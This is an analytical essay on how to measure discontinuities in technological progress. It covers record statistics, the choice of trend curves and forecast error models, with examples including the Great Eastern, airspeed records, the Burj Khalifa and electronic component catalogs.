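1. The largest ship in the world is always at least as large as the largest ship in the Royal Navy.
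2. In 1855 the largest ship in the world was the passenger liner Persia, which was only about 4 percent larger than the largest Royal Navy ship.
3. The world record therefore started at or above the naval record and ended barely above it, so it can't have grown much faster over the same period.
4. Giving the world record the fastest growth that these limits allow produces the smallest possible discontinuity for the Great Eastern.

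The largest Royal Navy ship had a tonnage of 1,522 in 1637, and Persia had a tonnage of 3,996 in 1855. On an exponential trend, the world record can't have grown faster than ln(3,996/1,522)/218, or about 0.00443 a year. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 22,990, so

D ≥ ln(22,990/3,996)/0.00443 − 3 ≈ 392 years

AI Impacts reports 416 years because it uses a naval ship as the previous record instead of Persia.

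The researchers assume that nobody launched a much larger ship between Persia and the Great Eastern, and they know of none. A single unknown ship would split the jump in two, but at the same rate, either that ship or the Great Eastern would still be at least 196 years early.

A forgotten ship from centuries earlier would be a bigger problem. If it was larger than Persia, Persia never held the record, and the growth leading up to the true record is unknown. Nuño Sempere notes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that the Thalamegos, a ship from around 200 BC, was 115 meters long, and that poorly documented Chinese or Javanese vessels may have been longer. Persia was about 121 meters long, so a ship slightly longer than the Thalamegos would have beaten it.

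The measure of size is also imperfect. The tonnage formula uses only a ship's length and width, and it is less suitable for steamships, which were longer for their width and needed space for engines. However, displacement, which measures a ship's weight, gives a similar discontinuity of 407 years. The choice of curve matters much more, since the discontinuity is only 11 years on the hyperbolic trend that also fits naval tonnage.

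Sempere's measure avoids the problem of missing early records by using later ships. The Great Eastern was 211 meters long, and no passenger ship exceeded that until 1899, so he counts it as a discontinuity of 41 years. Unknown ships from before 1858 can't change this figure, but the figure measures how long other builders took to make a longer ship, which also depends on when shipowners wanted a vessel that large.

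## What a series of records leaves out

Even a complete and accurate record series omits most of a technology's history. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the results of successive attempts, the record after n attempts is the running maximum:

M(n) = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

An attempt that falls short of the record leaves M unchanged, whether it nearly succeeded or failed completely. For example, AI Impacts infers from an extensive list of V-2 test launches that only three set altitude records. The altitude series therefore doesn't show how many rockets the Germans launched, how many failed or how high a typical one flew.

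A running maximum also never falls, so it hides any decline. M'Hamdi and Jeong give an example from field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that customers can configure after buying them. In the nine years when the frontier for the number of logic cells on a chip did not advance, the median among the lower three quarters of products fell by an average of about 36 percent. Manufacturers could still make large chips, and may have added smaller ones to their catalogs. But the records would not show this change to a researcher who wanted to know what a typical buyer was getting.

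### Records without improvement

The number of attempts matters most for judging whether a record means progress, because records keep appearing as attempts accumulate, even when nothing improves. This is the basic result of the theory of records, which, according to the publisher of the textbook *Records*, Chandler formulated in 1952.

Suppose that attempts are independent, that the range of likely results never changes, and that there are no ties. The best of the first n results is then equally likely to be any one of them. Attempt n sets a record only if it is the best so far, so its chance of doing so is 1/n. As *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows, the expected number of records therefore grows very slowly:

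1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.577

| Attempts | Expected records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

Not counting the first attempt, which is always a record, a thousand attempts with an unchanging technology should break the record six or seven times. The argument depends only on the order of the results, so it applies equally to rockets, ships and chess programs.

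Long periods without a record are normal too. After n attempts, the chance that the next w attempts produce no record is n/(n + w), so a record that stands after 100 attempts has an even chance of surviving another 100. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, notes that the average wait between records is infinite, because a few waits are extremely long. It is easier to estimate when the previous record occurred. If attempt 1,000 sets a record, the previous record is about equally likely to be any of the earlier attempts. *Records in a changing world* concludes that records can be predicted only with hindsight. A series with long plateaus and occasional records is therefore no evidence of breakthroughs, since luck alone produces the same pattern.

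### How large the jumps are

The range of likely results determines how large records are, but not how many to expect. The size of a record depends on the upper tail, meaning how quickly the chance of an extreme result falls as the result gets better.

If results are equally likely anywhere below a ceiling, a new record removes on average half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the jumps shrink. If the distribution of results has an exponential tail, the average jump stays the same. With a power-law tail, the jumps grow. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a new record is on average twice the old one.

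| Results | Average size of the next jump | Effect of ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to a ceiling | half the remaining gap | closes about 90 percent of the gap |
| Exponential, averaging m | m | adds about 2.3m to the record |
| Power law, with chance 1/x² | equal to the current record | multiplies the typical record by about 3.2 |

These jumps can count as discontinuities. Suppose someone tests an unchanging machine once a year, and its results follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 units. Over the first 100 years the record should rise by about 42 units, or 0.42 units a year. The next record will exceed the old one by 10 units on average, or about 24 years of progress at that rate. If it comes five years after the last one, D is about 19 years, a moderate discontinuity. More often the next record takes so long that it falls behind the trend, but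 a researcher who looks through many series will find some records that came early.

A burst of effort makes a jump in the record much more likely. If people test the same machine 900 times in the year after those first 100 attempts, the record should rise by about 23 units. That is a discontinuity of about 53 years, even though the machine has not improved in a century.

### Better technology or more attempts

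Steady improvement changes how often records occur. In the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick introduced what Wergen calls the linear drift model. In this model, the average result rises by a fixed amount with each attempt, while the scatter around it stays the same. As long as the scatter has a finite average, the chance of a record eventually settles at a constant level instead of falling toward zero.

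For one common distribution, the Gumbel, the chance that attempt n sets a record has an exact formula:

P(n) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

Here c is the improvement per attempt, in units of the distribution's scale. With c = 0.01, each attempt improves the average by about 0.8 percent of a standard deviation. The first 100 attempts then yield 5.7 records on average, compared with 5.2 for an unchanging technology, a difference far too small to detect. After 1,000 attempts the averages are 15.1 and 7.5, and the improvement is fairly clear.

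In this example, the record eventually rises as fast as the average result, by 0.01 per attempt, but only about one attempt in a hundred sets a record. Each new record must therefore beat the last, on average, by as much as the average result improves over about a hundred attempts. So a technology's record can move in large steps even when the technology improves at a steady rate.

Records can be broken at a steady rate just because the number of attempts is growing. In 1975 Yang proposed a model in which sports records come from a growing population of athletes. If the number of attempts grows by 5 percent a year, each year contains just under 5 percent of all attempts to date. Each year therefore has the same chance of producing a new record, even if the athletes never get better.

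If results follow a Gumbel distribution, the best of N results has exactly the same distribution as a single result with ln(N) added to it. If the number of attempts grows by about 1 percent a year, no statistical test of the yearly bests could distinguish them from those of a technology that improves by 0.01 a year with constant effort.

If the results of attempts follow a distribution with a power-law tail, steady percentage growth in the number of attempts produces an exponential trend in the record. For example, if the chance that an attempt exceeds x is 1/x², quadrupling the number of attempts doubles the typical record, so 5 percent annual growth in attempts raises the record by about 2.5 percent a year. The smooth growth in transistors per chip, which has required more and more research effort, may be partly due to this effect.

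Such a trend counts as progress only if people can repeat the result. Once a chemist happens upon a compound that superconducts at 93 kelvins, other laboratories can make it, so the lucky find permanently improves what people can do. But when a sailing ship crosses the ocean quickly because of favorable winds, the next captain can't cross any faster as a result.

### What records alone can show

Records are much more informative when the number of attempts is known. Suppose an engineer wants to find the weakest of 100 wooden boards. She loads the first board until it breaks, then loads each later board only up to the lowest breaking load so far. Only boards that set a new low will break, so she should lose about five of the 100. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* takes its title from a test like this.

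The surviving boards are also informative, since each is at least as strong as the record at the time. If 200 boards in a row survive the same load, the chance that the next one breaks is probably well below 1 in 50. *Parametric and Nonparametric Inference from Record-Breaking Data* (Gulati and Padgett, 2003) covers ways to estimate a distribution from records, including methods that assume no particular shape for it, and ways to predict the next record from earlier ones.

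Historians of technology rarely know how many attempts failed to set a record. Wergen describes the same difficulty in athletics, where leaderboards list a few very good performances and nobody knows the total number of attempts. Gembris and colleagues, whose work he reviews, instead estimated the average and spread of athletes' performances, then tested whether the observed records could have occurred without any change in ability. They could not rule this out in 50 to 80 percent of track and field events.

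In some of the other events, records changed abruptly. Times in several long-distance races improved drastically after athletes began using the blood-doping drug erythropoietin. The throwing events have seen almost no new records since laboratories became able to detect anabolic drugs. The throwing records show that improvement stopped, but not whether throwers got worse.

A researcher can tell from dates and values alone that someone had achieved a certain level by a certain date. If the number of attempts per year was roughly constant, the sizes of the jumps also give some idea of the tail of the distribution. But the researcher can't distinguish better technology from more attempts without outside evidence on effort, such as the number of ships in service or laboratories in a field.

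### Columbus's second voyage

A record set after very few attempts may be weak evidence of technological progress. On Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, in 1493, his ships averaged 5.8 knots, which AI Impacts counts as a large discontinuity of 1,465 years of progress. But with the same ships, crews and range of winds, a second voyage has an even chance of beating the first.

AI Impacts does not think better ships caused the jump after Columbus's first voyage. Crossing times vary, the crew had gained experience, and Columbus now knew where he was going, having reached the Americas by accident the first time. If people had already crossed many times, his first voyage would probably not have held the record.

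The very slow earlier trend explains the size of the jump, which an even chance of a record does not. That trend starts around the year 1000. If it was linear, a discontinuity of 1,465 years means that the second voyage's gain in speed over the first was about three times the first voyage's gain over the medieval estimate. That could be a modest gain in knots, but it looks enormous because speeds had apparently risen so little in five centuries. A few more crossings before 1493 might have removed most of the jump.

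### Competition on the Atlantic

Between 1841 and 1909, when shipping companies competed for the fastest crossing, only one ship reached the ten-year threshold. Aircraft records after the 1919 flight were less frequent and more often counted as discontinuities, with jumps of 19 years in 1938, 25 in 1945, 19 in 1973 and 21 in 1974. AI Impacts treats this contrast as weak evidence that jumps are more common in metrics that receive less attention.

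The subsonic record of 1979 supports this idea. The captain's account suggests the attempt was largely unplanned, yet the same flight would have topped AI Impacts' list at any time before 1973. Since the aircraft dated from 1965, an airline could probably have made such a flight years before Concorde if it had wanted to.

The ten-year threshold does not explain the contrast between liners and aircraft, because it was far stricter for aircraft. Ten years of progress was about 2 knots for the liners and about 160 knots for aircraft shortly before Concorde. The total number of crossings does not explain it either, since airlines eventually crossed the Atlantic far more often than liners had. But crossings in which someone tried to go as fast as possible became rarer.

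Aircraft may also have improved in larger steps than ships, with each new model much faster than the last. However, the general airspeed record, which pilots pursued directly, had only one discontinuity of more than ten years. This suggests that the fastest aircraft improved fairly smoothly and that the jumps in crossing speed came from infrequent attempts. But many of the fastest aircraft could not fly far enough to cross an ocean, so the need for range may have caused some of the jumps, as it did in 1919. Missing records could also account for part of the contrast between ships and aircraft, since the Blue Riband is much better documented than later flights.

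A list of the fastest crossing in each year, whether or not it set a record, would help separate these explanations. If new aircraft usually crossed well below their top speed, effort was probably the main cause. If the fastest crossing speed rose sharply whenever a new model entered service, the main cause was probably the technology.

### Data that include every attempt

Some modern datasets include failed attempts. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analyzed about 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas. The areas include data-science contests, superconducting materials, AI benchmarks, Formula 1 racing and an experiment in which volunteers improved a wheel. In the examples they plot, average performance improves only modestly over time, and poor attempts remain common at late stages.

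In all nine areas, records accumulated faster than they would have if the technology had not improved, but more slowly than attempts. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would multiply the expected number of records by about 1.4 if nothing improved, and by 10 if every attempt had the same chance of setting one. In Yin and Wang's model, where the number of records grows roughly as n/ln(n) for n attempts, the factor is about 6.7. Luck alone would have produced far fewer records, which is good evidence that most of them reflect real improvement.

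In the model, a radical attempt starts from scratch, while an incremental one changes a single component of the best existing solution. People work on that component until they improve it, then move to the next, where improvements are easier to find. Records therefore come in bursts, followed by long waits once the easy gains are gone.

Waits tend to be longer when the last record is older, which fits this picture. However, permanent differences between contests could produce the same pattern. If some contests are easy to improve on and others have little room left for improvement, a contest that has gone a long time without a record is more likely to be one with little room left. Its long wait would then not be evidence of bursts within a single contest.

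M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalog data suggest that this concern is reasonable. In their series, another substantial advance seemed to become less likely as time passed since the last one. They compared this pattern with random rearrangements of the same advances. It was barely distinguishable from chance when advances could move anywhere in a series (p = 0.048), and indistinguishable from chance when they could move only within eight-year blocks (p = 0.72). The stricter comparison allows for slow changes in the rate of progress, which alone may explain the apparent clustering. However, their data are yearly and count only large gains, so this does not directly test Yin and Wang's result.

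The rate of new records also depends on whether competitors can see the current best solution. In a series of programming contests on difficult optimization problems, organizers at first let everyone see every solution, and later kept solutions private for the first two days of each contest. Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records in the open periods as in private periods of the same length. When solutions were private, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

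More records do not necessarily mean faster progress. When everyone can copy the leader, many people can claim small improvements that the leader might otherwise have combined into one large step. The study counts records regardless of size, so it can't show how much of the difference is extra progress. Either way, openness matters to a researcher looking for discontinuities, because a secretive field may produce fewer and larger jumps than an open one with the same rate of progress.

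### Steps in product performance

Sood and Tellis (2005), whom M'Hamdi and Jeong cite, followed 14 technologies in four markets over calendar time. They found that performance rose in steps separated by periods of limited improvement, rather than along a single S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

This is useful evidence against forecasts that assume each technology follows a single S-curve. It is weaker evidence for sudden progress, because a series of records rises in steps even when the technology improves steadily. To show that progress is uneven, a researcher needs to compare the steps with those that steady improvement or chance would produce.

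M'Hamdi and Jeong's results allow such a comparison. They count an advance when their 99th-percentile frontier has risen by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (about 26 percent) since the most recent earlier year with at least 40 products. An episode is a run of consecutive calendar years that each have an advance. In their 29 hand-picked series, 77.8 percent of episodes lasted one observed year, and this share stayed between 72 and 83 percent for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30.

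For a second measure, they took every advance with data for the following two calendar years and calculated how much of the three-year improvement came from the first gain. For gains g₁, g₂ and g₃ on the logarithmic scale, the share is

g₁ / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

It averaged 79.3 percent across 73 such windows. If progress were even, the share would be one third.

### Could the method produce these results?

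Some of the apparent concentration of progress comes from using yearly data. Any improvement within a calendar year counts as a single step, however gradual it was from month to month. Missing years can have a larger effect. If performance rises by 10 percent a year for three years, but the first two years have too few products to be included, the data show one gain of 33 percent. This counts as an advance that lasted one observed year, although no single year's gain came close to the threshold.

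The choice of windows also raises the first gain's share, because a window qualifies only if its first year has a large gain. For example, if someone repeatedly rolls three dice and keeps only the trials in which the first die shows a six, that die supplies on average 48 percent of the total, even though the dice are identical.

An unusually good year raises the running maximum, which then stays flat until a later year exceeds it, even if the underlying technology is still improving. Using the 99th percentile helps little in a year with 40 products, because it then depends almost entirely on the best one or two.

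Simple calculations show how much these effects could matter. The table compares the published figures with those that four imaginary processes would produce.

| Process | Episodes lasting one year | First gain's share of three-year improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the 29 series | 78% | 79% |
| Rise of 30 percent every year | 0% | 33% |
| Equal advances at random in 11 percent of years | 89% | 89% |
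| Equal advances at random in 22 percent of years | 78% | 80% |
| Steady 7 percent annual rise with random scatter | about 95% | about 90% |

The two published figures fit random advances well, though they clearly do not fit a perfectly smooth rise. If each year has the same independent chance p of an advance, an episode ends after one year with probability 1 − p. Setting p to 22 percent reproduces both figures almost exactly. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider set of 204 series, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent. At that rate, chance alone would make advances even more isolated than those observed in the 29 series. The high share of one-year episodes therefore shows mainly that large advances are uncommon.

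The last row applies the linear drift model, with a Gumbel distribution, to yearly values. The chance that the running maximum gains more than d in a year is eventually

(e^c − 1) / (e^c − 1 + e^d)

where c is the yearly improvement and both are in units of the distribution's scale. If that scale is 0.1 on the logarithmic axis, a steady improvement of 7 percent a year makes c equal to 0.3, and the threshold for an advance makes d equal to 1. Apparent advances then occur in about 11 percent of years, the same as in the wider set, although the underlying technology never jumps. This requires the yearly values to vary by about a third from chance alone, which seems plausible for years with few products but less so for years with thousands.

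These calculations don't show that electronic components improved smoothly, because a technology that advances in rare, unpredictable leaps would also match the rows for random advances. The published figures aren't enough to tell real leaps from steady improvement that looks stepped because the yearly measure is noisy. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that establishing a mechanism would require comparisons with smooth-progress and rare-event models. Repeating the analysis with only the years that have many products would be a good start, since that should remove most of the random scatter and keep any real leaps.

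### The products below the frontier

The figure of 1.46 percent of products near the frontier is less vulnerable to these problems. Because the frontier is a 99th percentile, about 1 percent of products must reach it in the year that sets it, but many more could lie just below it. If all products in a field were nearly equal, almost all of them would count as near the frontier. Even under the much looser standard of at least half the frontier value, the median share is only 4.35 percent. A record series for these components therefore describes a small and unusual part of the market.

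M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether information about the rest of the market helps predict the next advance by comparing two forecasting models. The simpler model used four facts about the frontier's own history, such as its recent change and the time since its last advance. The other added twenty facts about the wider population of products, including the number of competing manufacturers and the movement of typical products. They trained each model only on earlier years and measured the chance that it would rank a series about to advance above one that was not.

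The additional information made the forecasts worse. It lowered that chance by about 4 percentage points on average and made the rankings worse in 15 of 19 test years. Advances that the larger model gave a 30 to 40 percent chance occurred only 10 percent of the time.

This is some evidence in favor of simple record series, at least for forecasting, but it is weak. Some of the early models had as few as 55 observations to learn from, and adding twenty variables can easily make a model overfit so little data. The catalogs also lack prices, sales and research spending, so the test did not include direct measures of effort. Of the facts that a record series omits, these would best help a researcher tell a better technology from a more determined search.

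## Choosing the past trend

To work out the value that the past trend predicts, the researcher has to choose a curve, a starting year and a way to calculate the rate. Any of these choices can turn a large discontinuity into a small one.

### How AI Impacts sets the expected rate

AI Impacts assumes progress is linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow some other curve, and the researchers don't usually search for a better fit. They tend to treat a series as linear if it doesn't bend upward, and they lean toward exponential in ambiguous cases.

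Using only the first and last values of a period, instead of a line of best fit, can change the result. Suppose a metric stood at 100 in 1900, 101 in 1910, 102 in 1920, 103 in 1930 and 140 in 1940, then reached 180 in 1945. The average rate from 1900 to 1940 is one unit a year. At that rate the last gain of 40 units would have taken 40 years instead of five, so it came 35 years early. A line of best fit through the first five values rises by only 0.82 units a year and passes below the 1940 record. It predicts about 130 for 1945, which makes the new value 61 years early. Starting from the last record makes sense if people who reached 140 could do so again, but the fitted line would be better if 140 was a fluke.

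When progress speeds up, the researchers wait for two fast steps in a row before adopting the faster rate, and they start the new trend at the third point. This stops one odd record from changing the trend, but it can count a single acceleration as two jumps. For example, the Metropolitan Life Tower was only 27 meters taller than the Singer Building, which opened a year earlier. It counts as a discontinuity of 320 years because those 27 meters would have taken 321 years at the expected rate but took only one.

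### Jumps in level and changes in rate

On March 10, 1956, the test pilot Peter Twiss flew a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, at 1,132 miles per hour. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, he beat the previous year's record by more than 300 miles per hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the earlier data as linear, averaging a gain of 16 miles per hour a year. At that rate, Twiss's gain of about 310 miles per hour would have taken a little over 19 years. Subtracting the seven months since the previous record leaves about 19 years.

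Afterward the record rose much faster. From the Delta 2's speed to the 1965 record of 2,070 miles per hour, it rose by an average of about 100 miles per hour a year, six times the old rate. AI Impacts gives an average of 129 miles per hour a year until 1965, but that figure includes the jump because it starts from the record before the Delta 2.

A jump in level raises a metric once, and progress then continues at the old pace. A change in rate may involve no jump, but it takes the metric further from the old trend every year. The Delta 2's flight involved both. Even at the faster pace of 100 miles per hour a year, its gain of 310 in seven months was about two and a half years early. But the change in rate eventually mattered more. Continuing the old pace from 1956 would have given a prediction of about 1,280 miles per hour for 1965, nearly 800 too low. Progress then slowed, and the 1976 record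 of 2,193 miles per hour was a gain of only 11 miles per hour a year since 1965.

Grace found that jumps and changes in rate often go together. By her quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, people who see a jump should expect more fast progress soon. However, the pattern can also arise from measuring the later rate from before the jump. If a metric that gains one unit a year jumps by 100 units and then goes back to gaining one a year, it gains 110 units over the ten years that begin just before the jump, or 11 a year, although the underlying pace never changed. The rates before and after a jump are comparable only if both exclude the jump.

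### Great Eastern and the hyperbola

The discontinuity of about 400 years for the Great Eastern assumes that ship size grew exponentially. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola also describes the growth of Royal Navy ships well. Its growth rate keeps rising until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The equation for a ship's tonnage, T, is

T = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants, so 1/T³ falls in a straight line. By 1855, 1/T³ for the largest naval ship was down to about 6 percent of its value in 1637. At the same pace it would reach zero about 14 years later, in 1869, when the curve predicts infinitely large ships.

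The Great Eastern appeared three years after that last naval record, so on this curve it was about 11 years early. A ship a hundred times larger would also have been 11 years early, since the curve reaches every size by 1869. Using displacement instead of tonnage gives 13 years. All 17 discontinuities of more than ten years in the two naval series disappear.

The Great Eastern was still unusually large for its time, whichever trend is used. For 1858, the exponential trend predicts a largest ship of about 3,900 tons and the hyperbola about 4,200. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 22,990, more than five times either prediction. The ship was ahead of the two trends by such different numbers of years only because the hyperbola was about to become almost vertical.

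There are also reasons to distrust the hyperbola as a forecast. Its results depend on the chosen power of T, and a hyperbola in which 1/T falls in a straight line would make the Great Eastern about 115 years early. That version fits the earlier ships less well, since it puts the Queen of 1839 about 26 years ahead of trend instead of 8. But even the better-fitting curve failed soon after the Great Eastern, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

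### Land speed on one line or several

AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed if it draws one line through the whole history, but finds four if it divides the history into several lines. These are of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, and jet-propelled cars caused all of them. The rate of progress was 1.8 miles per hour per year until the second jet car of 1964, then rose to 164 miles per hour per year through 1965.

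The shorter trend lines produce jumps because the record had barely moved between 1947 and the arrival of the jet cars. Over a longer period, the jet cars' speeds are close to the trend. The official record rose from 124 miles per hour in 1914 to 394 in 1947, or about 8 a year. At that rate it would have reached 533 by October 1964, when a jet car reached 537. The jet cars made up for 16 slow years in several steps, each smaller than ten years of progress at the long-run rate.

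Grace suggests that it is arguably reasonable to expect short-term trends as well defined as these to continue. A forecaster in 1962 who had seen almost no change for 15 years would have had good reason to expect that to continue. In either case, she considers the changes in rate more fundamental than the jumps.

### Was the Burj Khalifa on trend?

AI Impacts puts the Burj Khalifa 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings, but Barr (2017) argues in a post that the tower's height "represents a logical progression since 1890". He calculates that the height of the world's tallest building grew by an average of 1.67 percent a year, from 119 meters in 1900 to the Burj Khalifa's 828.

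That calculation ends with the Burj Khalifa, so the average can't show whether the building was ahead of its time. If it had been two kilometers tall, the growth rate would have been higher. A fair test would stop at the previous record-holder, Taipei 101, which reached 509 meters in 2004. The table shows the results of this test for two curves and two starting points, the 119-meter building of 1900 and the Empire State Building of 1931.

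| Trend up to Taipei 101 | Expected growth | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential since 1900 | 1.4 percent a year | 29 |
| Linear since 1900 | 3.8 meters a year | 79 |
| Exponential since 1931 | 0.4 percent a year | 116 |
| Linear since 1931 | 1.8 meters a year | 176 |

Using Barr's long exponential trend makes the jump much smaller, but it still equals well over ten years of progress at the past rate. The starting year matters even more than the curve. Height grew quickly up to 1931 and slowly for the next seven decades, so a trend that includes the early skyscrapers predicts taller buildings. Barr notes that the Burj Khalifa was 319 meters taller than the next tallest building, and answers both "yes" and "no" to whether it was a freak.

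### What a year of progress is worth

A year of progress is a much bigger change in a fast-improving technology than in a slow one. Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2 percent a year, while the cost of DRAM, a type of computer memory, fell by about 36 percent a year. If milk became 20 percent cheaper in one year, the drop would equal about 11 years of progress, making it a moderate discontinuity of 10 years. If DRAM became ten times cheaper in one year, the drop would equal about five years of progress, a discontinuity of four years.

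This measure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how far ahead of schedule a technology is. Users of DRAM would have had a tenfold improvement within about five years anyway, whereas buyers of milk would have waited a decade for a 20 percent improvement. It is a misleading measure of how much a jump would disrupt people's lives, because a tenfold change may leave them far less time to adjust than a small one.

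Taking logarithms, as the formula for exponential trends does, can also change the measured size of a discontinuity. Suppose a metric was 10 in 1900, 100 in 2000 and 200 in 2005. On a linear trend of 0.9 units a year, the rise to 200 came 106 years early, which is a large discontinuity. On an exponential trend, which doubles about every 30 years, it came only 25 years early.

Logarithms can also make a jump larger. If a cost falls from 50 to 40 dollars over ten years and then to 20 in the next year, a linear trend gives a discontinuity of 19 years and an exponential one gives 30. Under the exponential trend, the yearly savings in dollars shrink as the cost falls, so the cost takes longer to reach 20 dollars.

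### Which jumps are robust?

AI Impacts (2015) lists 88 discontinuities in its summary of the investigation, and the researchers judged only 20 of them robust. Large discontinuities were robust more often. Of the 39 discontinuities of at least a hundred years, 14 were robust, compared with 6 of the 49 smaller ones.

Grace made these judgments herself and required a bigger jump when the trend was more ambiguous. For example, she did not count a sudden rise in the maximum intensity of artificial light, even though the argon flashes that caused it were about a thousand years ahead of the estimated trend.

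Checking whether a jump remains after small changes to the trend is a weaker test. The record for the longest bridge span, the distance between two neighboring supports, has eight discontinuities of more than ten years. AI Impacts reports that five of these remain when the trend is extrapolated slightly differently. Yet the only span Grace considers clearly out of line with the past is the George Washington Bridge's, which had a very thin deck for its length. Bridge spans had grown so unevenly that a jump could exceed several similar trend lines and still not be surprising.

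The shape of the trend also seems to matter. Grace reports that all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have them. One explanation is that researchers can easily extrapolate the wrong curve when the shape is unclear. But a jump can also change how they classify the shape, for instance by making a straight series bend upward. The finding therefore can't show that an unclear shape predicts a later jump. To test that, researchers would have to classify each trend using only the data from before its first discontinuity.

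The main weakness of these judgments is that Grace made them after seeing the jumps. The method also includes no estimate of how often ordinary progress should produce a jump that passes.

### Describing history or simulating a forecast

The choice of past trend can depend on whether a researcher wants to describe how a technology progressed or to find out how wrong people would have been if they had tried to predict it.

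The 351-year figure for the first non-stop Atlantic flight is based on a linear trend in the speed of liners, from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909. With an exponential trend between the same two speeds, the flight would have been only about 100 years early. Both trends were plausible in 1919, but later voyages showed that the linear one described ships better. A historian should therefore use the linear trend, but someone measuring how much the flight would have surprised a forecaster in 1919 should not, because the forecaster had not seen those voyages.

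Forecasters may also know things that are not in the series. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 was more than a thousand years ahead of the previous trend in message speed. The first cable had been extremely slow and had worked for only about a month, as Grace notes, while cables elsewhere performed much better. Engineers in 1865 would therefore have asked when someone would get a normal cable working across the Atlantic, rather than extrapolating from centuries of ship crossings and one faulty cable.

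In other cases people at the time knew less than historians do now. Governments kept their nuclear weapons programs secret, and a builder in one part of the world may never have heard of a taller tower in another. AI Impacts partly imitates a forecast by calculating each trend from earlier data only. But the data come from sources that researchers compiled long afterward, and the calculation ignores most of what experts knew at the time. The results therefore describe how metrics changed better than they measure how surprised anyone was.

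### Forecasts with a margin of error

A single predicted value can't show whether a miss is surprising. For that, a researcher needs a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability. Farmer and Lafond calculate such ranges for the cost of technologies with a model called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. In a random walk, a good year permanently affects the years that follow because the next change starts from the new level, whereas in an ordinary line of best fit it has no effect on them.

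The model also supports AI Impacts' way of calculating rates. The best estimate of μ is the average of the past yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last values because the others cancel in the sum. The forecast starts from the latest value, as in AI Impacts' formula.

If the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to predict the cost τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

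The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from uncertainty about the trend, and it grows faster because a mistaken rate adds to the error every year. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the typical error one year ahead.

On an exponential trend, the forecast error is simply the size of the discontinuity, D, multiplied by the growth rate. A researcher can therefore convert years into standard deviations:

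surprise = (growth rate × D) / (K × √(τ + τ²/m))

For the naval tonnage records from 1637 to 1855, K is roughly 0.017, so a typical yearly shock is under 2 percent. By that measure, the Great Eastern was around 60 standard deviations larger than expected. This number is only a rough guide, because records can't fall as a random walk can. But the margin is so wide that the choice between an exponential and a hyperbola doesn't matter, since both predict a ship of about 4,000 tons.

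### How well the forecasts worked

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For various past dates, they used only the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared these 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

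The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year, the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors. The amount of carryover is uncertain, because the value that best matched the errors was 0.63, while estimates from individual technologies averaged about 0.25.

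They also found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme yearly changes were not much more common than in a normal distribution. This is some evidence against frequent sudden jumps, at least in costs. Forecasts improved as the researchers used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in their main comparison. That favors long trends over short ones in disputes like the one over land speed, although a result from a few decades of cost data may not apply to trends in ships and towers that span centuries.

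Technologies that improved faster also varied more. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The table uses this relationship to show how surprising a ten-year discontinuity would be if it came one year after the last value, ignoring any carryover and uncertainty about the trend.

| Yearly improvement (logarithmic) | Typical K | Surprise of a ten-year discontinuity |
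|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 4 standard deviations |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 7 standard deviations |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 standard deviations |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 13 standard deviations |

For technologies that improve by more than about 10 percent a year, a discontinuity equal to a given number of years of past progress is about equally surprising however fast the technology improves. Measuring jumps in years exaggerates their importance mainly when the past trend is slow. Many of AI Impacts' longest series grew by far less than 1 percent a year before their jumps, so a jump of ten years' progress in them could easily be noise.

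The time span of a forecast also matters. Farmer and Lafond applied their full model to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980 and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. They gave only a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be as high as in 2013. Their figures imply a median forecast of about 15 cents and a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. A price of 3 cents in 2030 would be a moderate discontinuity, 16 years ahead of trend, but still within that interval. So far the direction of the forecast looks right. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that panel prices fell dramatically between 2022 and 2025, then stayed fairly stable into early 2026.

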